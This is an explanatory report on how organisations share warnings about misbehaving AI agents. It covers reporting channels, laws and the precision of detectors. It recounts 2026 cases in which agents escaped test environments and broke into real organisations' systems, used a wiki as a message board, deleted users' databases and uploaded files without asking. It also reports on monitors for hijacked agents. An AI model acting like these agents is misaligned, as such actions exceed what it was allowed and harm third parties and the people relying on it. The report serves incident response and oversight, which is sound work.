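# Sharing warnings about misbehaving AI systems between organisations without spreading false alarms

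## Why one organisation's AI incident concerns others

Many organisations now run the same few AI models, often as agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, with access to files, websites and other software. If a model misbehaves at one organisation, others may have the same problem without knowing it, and a warning can give them time to check. But a mistaken warning can lead an organisation to switch off a working system, and several false alarms in a row teach people to ignore the next warning. Security teams, public health agencies and email operators have exchanged similar warnings for decades. AI developers and their customers have had much less practice, and a run of incidents in 2026 tested how they share warnings.

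### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it.

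OpenAI's later technical report describes the events from its side. On 17 July, the day after the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert about a test run, but staff did not connect it to the intrusion. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account. Both companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

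Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged odd activity by agents taking the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned from OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company began a review on 23 July of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber security evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Claude had been using.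 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by publication, and neither had noticed anything.

In the two other cases, disclosure came late. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had started using a German-language programmers' wiki as a message board in May. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits and made the episode public. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company replied that it had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged a day later that it had not publicly disclosed this incident, and promised a framework for reporting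 such behaviour.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI's first notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after it had written up the incident, whereas Anthropic took three days over the same step.

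### The terms, with one example

A more ordinary failure from 2026 is a better example for defining terms. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and entire databases belonging to several users, after OpenAI had warned of possible risks. Suppose one of those users was a bookkeeping firm that had the model tidy its client records overnight.

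OpenAI is the *developer* because it built the model. The firm is the *deployer* because it runs an agent built on that model for its own purposes. In the morning an employee finds a client database missing, and a log shows the agent was in that folder at two o'clock. This is a *signal*, an unverified observation that may point to an incident. It becomes a *warning* once the firm passes it to other bookkeepers so that they can act, whether or not anyone has checked it. If the agent did delete the database, the event is an *incident*, meaning that an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary. If the agent gave the command but the database rejected it, the event is a *near miss*.

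A warning can be a *false alarm* in two ways. Suppose an organisation warns others that its AI agent deleted data. The warning may be wrong because the log was misleading and a colleague's script deleted the data. Or it may be true but not apply to a recipient whose own agent can read records but has no permission to delete them. Much of the difficulty in sharing AI warnings comes from this second kind, which the sender cannot eliminate however much it checks.

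Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident when harm has occurred and as a hazard when there is only a credible risk of it. Even this simple rule is hard to apply consistently. In the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), the monitor classified one press article about a study of deceptive models as a hazard and another article on the same research as background. The definition used here also includes crossed boundaries, which has the advantage of covering the Medicare breach, where the agent plainly went where it should not have but the damage is hard to identify.

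### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three activities whose names people often use interchangeably. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, in every direction, among developers, researchers and governments, and is aimed at prevention. *Incident reporting* is a formal notification to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. *Incident response* is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected developer's own teams.

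Hugging Face did all three within a week, rebuilding compromised machines, telling law enforcement and publishing an account for everyone else. OpenAI's email to Services Australia is harder to classify. Services Australia is a government agency, but OpenAI wrote to it as the owner of a breached server, and the Forum lists affected parties under response. Warnings belong mostly under information sharing, though they don't fully fit the Forum's description of it as a steady exchange ahead of any particular event. A warning is prompted by a specific event and becomes less useful each day.

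The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, false positives and other worrying signals. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a legal obligation. Both points are sensible, but they also suit the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who would have to meet those duties. The wiki case counts against relying on goodwill alone, since the public account came from outsiders. Mandatory reporting would have been an awkward fit too, because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, a dormant wiki full of agent posts does not fit cleanly into any category in the European reporting code. Companies also have no standard way to report incidents to each other, which is why a coalition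 of more than 120 organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

### How an AI signal differs from a malware indicator

Cyber security has an established format for warnings called the *indicator*, a machine-readable sign of a threat, such as the internet address an attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A fingerprint is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files have identical fingerprints on any computer, so an organisation that receives a fingerprint can quickly check whether any of its machines has the file.

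A model's misbehaviour has no such fingerprint. A fingerprint of the model itself would match every deployer of that model, including the thousands whose agents deleted nothing. In the Hugging Face case, ordinary indicators (shared credentials, an account and a server name) did connect the two investigations, because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. The bookkeeping firm's missing database leaves nothing that another firm could search for.

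The behaviour may also fail to repeat. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported on a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. In 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, though the institute thought no real-world harm had resulted. Suppose the chance is the same in every run, about 8 percent, and a recipient of the warning tries to reproduce the behaviour by running the test ten times. The probability that it sees nothing at all is

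(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

The recipient would need about 35 runs to reduce the chance of missing the behaviour to 5 percent. For rarer behaviour, this kind of testing becomes impractical. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, and at that rate the recipient would need about 70,000 runs. A recipient that knew exactly which scenario to try would need fewer, since four of the six runs came from a single scenario. A recipient that cannot reproduce a fault has therefore learned little about whether the warning was right.

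An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on its prompt, tools and permissions. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real: Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 suspected the truth but reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both switched off safeguards that their customers get. Anthropic holds that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI stresses that its test settings do not reflect its commercial products. Although these are the developers' judgements of their own products, a deployer who knows only that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a company can infer very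 little about its own agent.

Unlike a malicious file, a hosted model can change after organisations start using it. Its developer can update it overnight and expose every deployer to the same fault at once, without any of them having done anything. A mild example is the updates that made OpenAI's models sycophantic (overly deferential to users), which VentureBeat noted the company later rolled back. A single repair by the developer can also end the problem for everyone, but a warning about last week's version may then be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Deployers that run a downloadable model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for its forensic work, avoid sudden changes but have to install any repair themselves.

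### The argument for sharing

For any one recipient, the argument for passing on a warning has four premises:

1. The failure can recur at the recipient's organisation.
2. The recipient can tell whether it is exposed.
3. There is something useful the recipient can do in time.
4. Acting costs less than the harm it avoids.

There is good evidence from 2026 that similar incidents recur, at least among developers and testers. A few days after Anthropic's account, OpenAI said that Irregular had found a case in which OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access and broke into a real website. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted how closely the case resembled Anthropic's. Two rival developers had much the same problem through one supplier. The concern for deployers is older: when the US cyber security agency CISA published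 a playbook for sharing AI threats in January 2025, Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) explained that a flaw in a model can affect any company running it in its own applications.

An AI incident does not concern other organisations if its cause was local. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since locked away, so no deployer will ever run it. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that some people at OpenAI regard the episode as a one-off for similar reasons. That seems right about the prototype, but it is doubtful that the behaviour was a one-off, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers do use, took a smaller part in the same intrusion, and the Medicare agent had been given an ordinary research task that involved no hacking.

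Whether the recipient of a warning can tell that it is exposed depends partly on its own records and partly on what the warning says. Anthropic could find out in a day because it had kept transcripts of its runs and had the staff to search them. A deployer that keeps no logs, or doesn't know which model is inside a product it bought, could not. Hugging Face could not name a model in its notice of 16 July because nobody there knew which one was involved, so readers could not check for it. Even OpenAI, which was better placed than anyone to recognise the agents, first asked about its own data.

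The bookkeeper's colleagues can act on a warning by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete, making a backup or going back to an older model. A warning doesn't allow useful action when only the developer can make the repair and switching off is impossible, or when it comes too late. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about three days and the public notice came three days after it ended, so the notice could help other organisations but could not stop the original attack. Services Australia opened its email twelve weeks after the agent had left, though it could still fix the security hole to keep out later intruders.

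Senders are most likely to forget how disruptive it is to act on a warning, because the disruption falls on the recipient. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Both had strong evidence of a serious problem in their own systems. A deployer with a second-hand report has much weaker evidence, and must weigh the loss of a working system against harm that may never happen. Whether acting is worthwhile depends on the precision of such warnings (the share that prove right), the base rate (how common the problem is), and the action requested. Removing one permission may take the bookkeeper ten minutes, and would be worth doing on evidence far too weak to justify shutting the agent down.

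Sharing can also help organisations work out what happened, a benefit this argument leaves out. Hugging Face, the victim, had evidence of the incident but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had evidence that its own agents had misbehaved but at first did not know what they had done outside the company. By comparing notes, the two learned more about what had happened, which would have been useful even if neither could avert any harm. Organisations that share only once all four premises clearly hold will miss the chance to connect evidence in this way.

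### How much there is to sort

On 26 September Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count covers internal tests and real use, and includes failed attempts. Some episodes come from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most caused no known real-world harm. The sources expected the total to grow.

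The number is less surprising given that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage amounts to many episodes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments, which Anthropic had designed so that the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes, nearly all of them irrelevant to a bookkeeping firm. Incidents that outsiders need to hear about can be rare. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found three.

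If organisations passed on every episode, the sorting would fall to recipients, who are less able to do it. At ten minutes each, 20,000 episodes would take each recipient more than 3,300 hours, about two years of one person's work. The Forum's brief calls such material "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. But very little gets out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an independent evaluator of AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. The list covers an earlier period than Mills' report and leaves out many lesser cases, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by differences in definition.

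The developer is therefore the first to sort incidents, and it naturally sorts them by how serious they look from inside the company. That can be a poor guide to who needs to know. The Medicare breach, for example, would rank low for harm. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government found that the agent had reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described what it did reach as "not particularly sensitive". Marles still called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable", and the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

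## The channels that exist and those proposed

An organisation with a warning about an AI system can already send it to several places, and companies and governments have proposed more. A firm like the bookkeepers would want to know who may report through each channel, who receives the report, what triggers one, how quickly it must be sent, and whether anyone verifies it before passing it on. Most channels serve developers or regulators, and the firm would receive news from few of them.

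### The agreement among developers

In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of this information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards). *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including clues to who is behind them. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or operating autonomously.

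Only signatories send and receive reports. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had exchanged material of the agreed kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum did not give the number of items shared, the typical delay or the error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement works well. It also described no deadline and no step for checking reports before they go out.

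Most of the Forum's examples concern people attacking models. An agent that deletes a client database with no attacker involved would fit these categories only loosely, as a weakness in the model's "intended functionality". The Hugging Face intrusion fits better, under capabilities of concern. Even so, although both companies belong to the Forum, Anthropic began its review in July after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may also have told other members privately, but if it did so much earlier, it is odd that Anthropic waited.

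The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to build further channels to governments and "relevant stakeholders" as needed, which could one day include deployers.

### What OpenAI publishes about its own models

After the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote rules for disclosing *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September 2026 together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

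- "Ready for disclosure": OpenAI publishes within six business days.
- "Minor investigation": OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation": publication takes longer. OpenAI expects to use this track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties.

An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

Six business days come to between eight and ten calendar days, and 12 come to between 16 and 18. The slowest track is for cases in which an agent has affected somebody outside OpenAI, which are the cases other organisations most need to hear about. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for this, since publishing how an agent got into a server before the owner had fixed the vulnerability would help the next intruder. But a short notice naming the model and the kind of action would reveal very little, and the framework allows OpenAI to issue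 an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

The case about file uploads is the most useful of the six to a deployer. In October 2025 and again in January 2026, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation or run an image search. A bookkeeping firm that knew of this could block such sites on the machine where its agent runs. The public report came about eleven months after the first upload. OpenAI may have taken part of that time to detect the behaviour, since it says it observed all six cases in the last six months.

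Only OpenAI's own staff verify these reports. The framework is also voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so the company can still withhold a case. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It has since disclosed cases more often, and had published 19 by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

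### A shared exchange for agent incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be the first exchange built for incidents involving AI agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, drafted it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, released the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. SAFE would be open to deployers, developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure.

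According to Axios, members would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system accessing or exploiting a third party's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation. That would help explain the incidents, but under SAFE Anthropic would still have to report them. The rule avoids arguments about what a model believed, which are very hard to settle from transcripts.

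Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, and Axios between them give the deadlines:

- As soon as possible: the member notifies the organisations affected.
- 72 hours: it tells customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- Four business days: it sends SAFE a confidential first report.
- 30 days: it publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow.
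- 90 days: it gives an update on repairs.

In the Medicare case, these terms would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia promptly instead of weeks later. They would have made less difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on Monday 20 July, so its report to SAFE would have been due on Friday 24 July. OpenAI made its public announcement three days before that deadline, and Anthropic had already started searching its own records by the time the report would have been due.

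The wiki case is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether posting on a dormant wiki counts as unauthorised access. The database deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol seem to fall outside all three kinds of event, because the agent destroyed its own deployer's data, reached no third party and leaked nothing. If Axios' list is complete, neither the bookkeepers nor anyone else affected by the same fault would have a duty to report their loss to SAFE.

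The deadlines also apply only to members, so none sets how soon SAFE must pass a warning to its other members, which is the deadline that matters to a deployer. The exchange would analyse incidents for recurring failures and recommend security controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that the exchange could publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. A reusable test would make a fault much easier to reproduce, but writing one takes time, and a recipient may want to withdraw a permission within hours of a warning.

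SAFE's best feature is the evidence it would have members keep: prompts, records of the agent's steps, the tools it called, and its identities, permissions and credentials. With these, somebody could check whether a warning was right and whether it applied to their own set-up. Justin Boitano of the chip maker Nvidia, one of the companies behind the draft, compared the *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools and observes everything it does) to an aircraft's flight recorder. He also cited NASA's aviation safety reporting system as the model for SAFE. In aviation, though, the two are separate. NASA's system collects confidential written accounts from pilots, controllers and other staff, mostly about events that didn't end in a crash, while accident investigators read the flight recorders. SAFE would ask a company for both an account and a recording of its own failure, without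 offering it legal protection in return.

In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and there has been no sign of a launch since. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. Without them, the exchange would depend on deployers and victims for reports about the two companies' models, which appear in most of this year's cases.

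### Plans in Washington and MITRE's scheme

American industries already share warnings about cyber attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, each of which serves one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first for a technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses quickly. This plan comes closer than the others to creating a channel that reaches ordinary organisations.

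The government's AI information-sharing centre was still only a plan when officials last gave a public update. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that on 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memo was circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. The centre does not appear to have launched since, so the government has not announced who may report, what triggers a report, how fast it would travel or who would verify it. Andersen wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group", but six months later the SAFE draft proposed a group much like that.

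Other federal efforts have focused on coordination. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cyber security vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible role in it. CISA still had none on 2 November, when Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* cited experts who thought the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

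Trump's AI task force met on 12 November, and its vice chair described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cyber security information, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force may shape future channels for warnings, but it is not one itself. The 2015 law that underpins the exchange of cyber threat information between American businesses was due to expire in December.

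MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has run the AI Incident Sharing initiative since October 2024. The initiative grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Anyone may submit an incident through a web form. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a trusted group, and it considers organisations that submit reports for membership in that group. The scheme has no reporting deadline, and MITRE does not commit to sharing reports within a set time. The bookkeeping firm could use it to report an incident, which it could not do through the Forum's agreement or OpenAI's framework. But it would hear about other firms' incidents only if MITRE let it into the group.

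MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, which introduced a reporting tool in July 2026, found that even experienced researchers often do not know where to submit a flaw, and that public awareness of coordinators such as MITRE and CISA is limited. Organisations also collect different information, classify harms in incompatible ways and follow different rules on what they may share. Reporting a flaw to one developer does not speed up reporting it to another, so whoever found the flaw has to notify each developer separately, which is a lot of work for a deployer that is also dealing with the loss of its client database.

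### Legal duties to report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents to the office. Most of the incidents the law defines involve physical harm or catastrophe, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An incident also counts, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

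New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline and requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Critical safety incidents also include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if death or bodily injury results. None of the three cases from 2026 comes near these levels of harm.

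New York's new AI office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November the office opened a portal where developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that an Illinois law will also start in 2027. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

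Deployers will see little of the information in New York's safety reports, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states pass confidential safety reports to each other through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators in states that don't require such reports, but the companies they oversee would benefit only if the regulators then issued their own warnings.

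Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law uses a threshold based on training computation, which takes no account of how much autonomy an agent has, what tools it can use or where it is running. And when organisations download an open model and run it themselves, the developer cannot see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers. This seems right for the bookkeepers' case, in which the developer might never learn of the deletion unless the firm complained. It would also bring in far more reports from people less able to check them, and Matias and Zhang warn that such reports will be unreliable until there are standards for writing them.

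In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets the deadlines. According to The Next Web, developers must report a serious cyber security breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The code also sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, and the public does not see them.

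### GovAI's findings and recommendations

The Hugging Face intrusion, one of the most serious known break-ins by AI agents, tested two of these regimes. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined the outcome in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (18 September 2026). According to the brief, California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU regime does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The public learned of this year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

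GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
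6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Better attribution would have saved Hugging Face and OpenAI several days of investigating the same intruder separately. Reporting from evaluations would have covered the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three incidents, since all began in tests. The near-miss proposal is more doubtful. The Forum believes broad duties would bury the serious cases, and the tens of thousands of episodes under examination give that concern some weight. Much depends on which near misses lawmakers include. If every failed attempt to leave a test environment counted, regulators would have to pick out the serious cases, as developers do, but with fewer staff. A duty limited to near misses in which an agent reached a real outside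 system would produce a much shorter list.

Only the seventh recommendation would send information out from the regulator and the developer, and GovAI mainly has other developers in mind as the recipients. Lessons also tend to come after an investigation, when it may be too late for a deployer to avoid the same fault.

### Which channels could reach a deployer within a day

Suppose OpenAI confirmed at 9 a.m. that GPT-5.6 Sol was deleting databases. The bookkeeping firm could learn of it by the next morning if OpenAI chose to publish an early notice. If SAFE were running and an agent had broken into the firm's own systems, the firm could also expect a direct message, though the harm might already be done by then. No channel entitles a firm to a prompt warning just because it runs the same model.

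The developer of a hosted model has contact details for its direct customers and could write to all of them within the hour, but none of these channels requires it to do so. A firm that uses the model through another company's product, or runs a downloaded copy, would be harder to reach.

| Channel | Who may report | Who receives | Trigger | Speed | Verification before passing on | Ordinary deployer within a day? |
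|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (in use) | Member firms | Member firms | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | No published deadline | None described | No |
| OpenAI's framework (in use) | OpenAI employees | The public | Misalignment in OpenAI's models | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | OpenAI's own teams | Only if OpenAI issues an early notice |
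| SAFE (draft) | Members, including deployers | Affected organisations, then SAFE; later the public | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | As soon as possible to those affected; 4 business days to SAFE | None required before direct notice; SAFE analyses reports later | Only if the incident affected that deployer |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Undecided | Probably AI firms, government and infrastructure operators | AI security threats | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly, if built for it |
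| MITRE AI Incident Sharing (in use) | Anyone | A trusted group | Incidents involving AI systems | No deadline | MITRE removes identifying details; no published standard of proof | Unlikely |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers; the public | State emergency office | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | No routine onward warning | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | State AI office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No routine onward warning | No |
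| EU code of practice (in force) | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | No routine onward warning | No |

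## When a warning is worth acting on

A bookkeeping firm that learns of a fault early enough to act still has to decide whether to switch off its agent. Even a good detector can produce more false warnings than true ones, and some of its warnings are still worth acting on.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose a developer runs an automated detector over every deployment of its agent to find those where the agent deletes data without permission, and warns the deployer of each one it flags. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty deployments that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of sound deployments that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all deployments that are faulty. A deployer who receives a warning needs to know the detector's *precision*, which is the share of flagged deployments that are faulty.

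Take a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, and a fault present in one deployment in 1,000. Among 100,000 deployments the results would be:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,088 deployers who receive a warning, 90 have the fault, so the precision is about 4.3 percent. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of sound deployments, but sound deployments outnumber faulty ones 999 to 1.

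Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any values. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. The chance that a deployment is both faulty and flagged is *sb*, and the chance that it is sound and flagged is *f*(1 − *b*). Precision is the first of these as a share of all flags:

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998) ≈ 0.043.

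Making the detector perfectly sensitive would raise its precision only to 4.8 percent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.2 percent would raise it to 31 percent. The base rate matters just as much. If one deployment in 100 had the fault, the original detector's precision would also be 31 percent, and if one in 10,000 had it, the precision would be below half a percent. Nobody knows the base rate of a new fault at first, so any early estimate of precision is rough.

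The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false, which weather forecasters call the *false alarm ratio*. In this example, the false alarm ratio is 95.7 percent, although the false positive rate is only 2 percent.

### What monitors of AI agents achieve

Some real detectors do worse than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One detector scored well on a common measure, ranking an attacked run as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 88 percent of the time. But when attacks made up 2 percent of runs and the detector's threshold was set to catch 80 percent of them, its precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 20 percent. At one attack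 in 1,000 runs, the precision would fall to 0.4 percent.

The precision also depended on which harmless runs the researchers included. With attacks still at 2 percent, precision was 11.7 percent against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9 percent against harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. A sender who quotes a precision should therefore describe the harmless runs used to measure it, because a deployer whose agent does unusual but legitimate work will get more false alarms than average.

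Anthropic has published better figures for the automatic check in Claude Code, its coding agent, which blocks commands that look dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick filter looks at each command first, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, adding the slower model cut the false positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. If we assume, for comparison, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the slower model would raise precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. The miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent.

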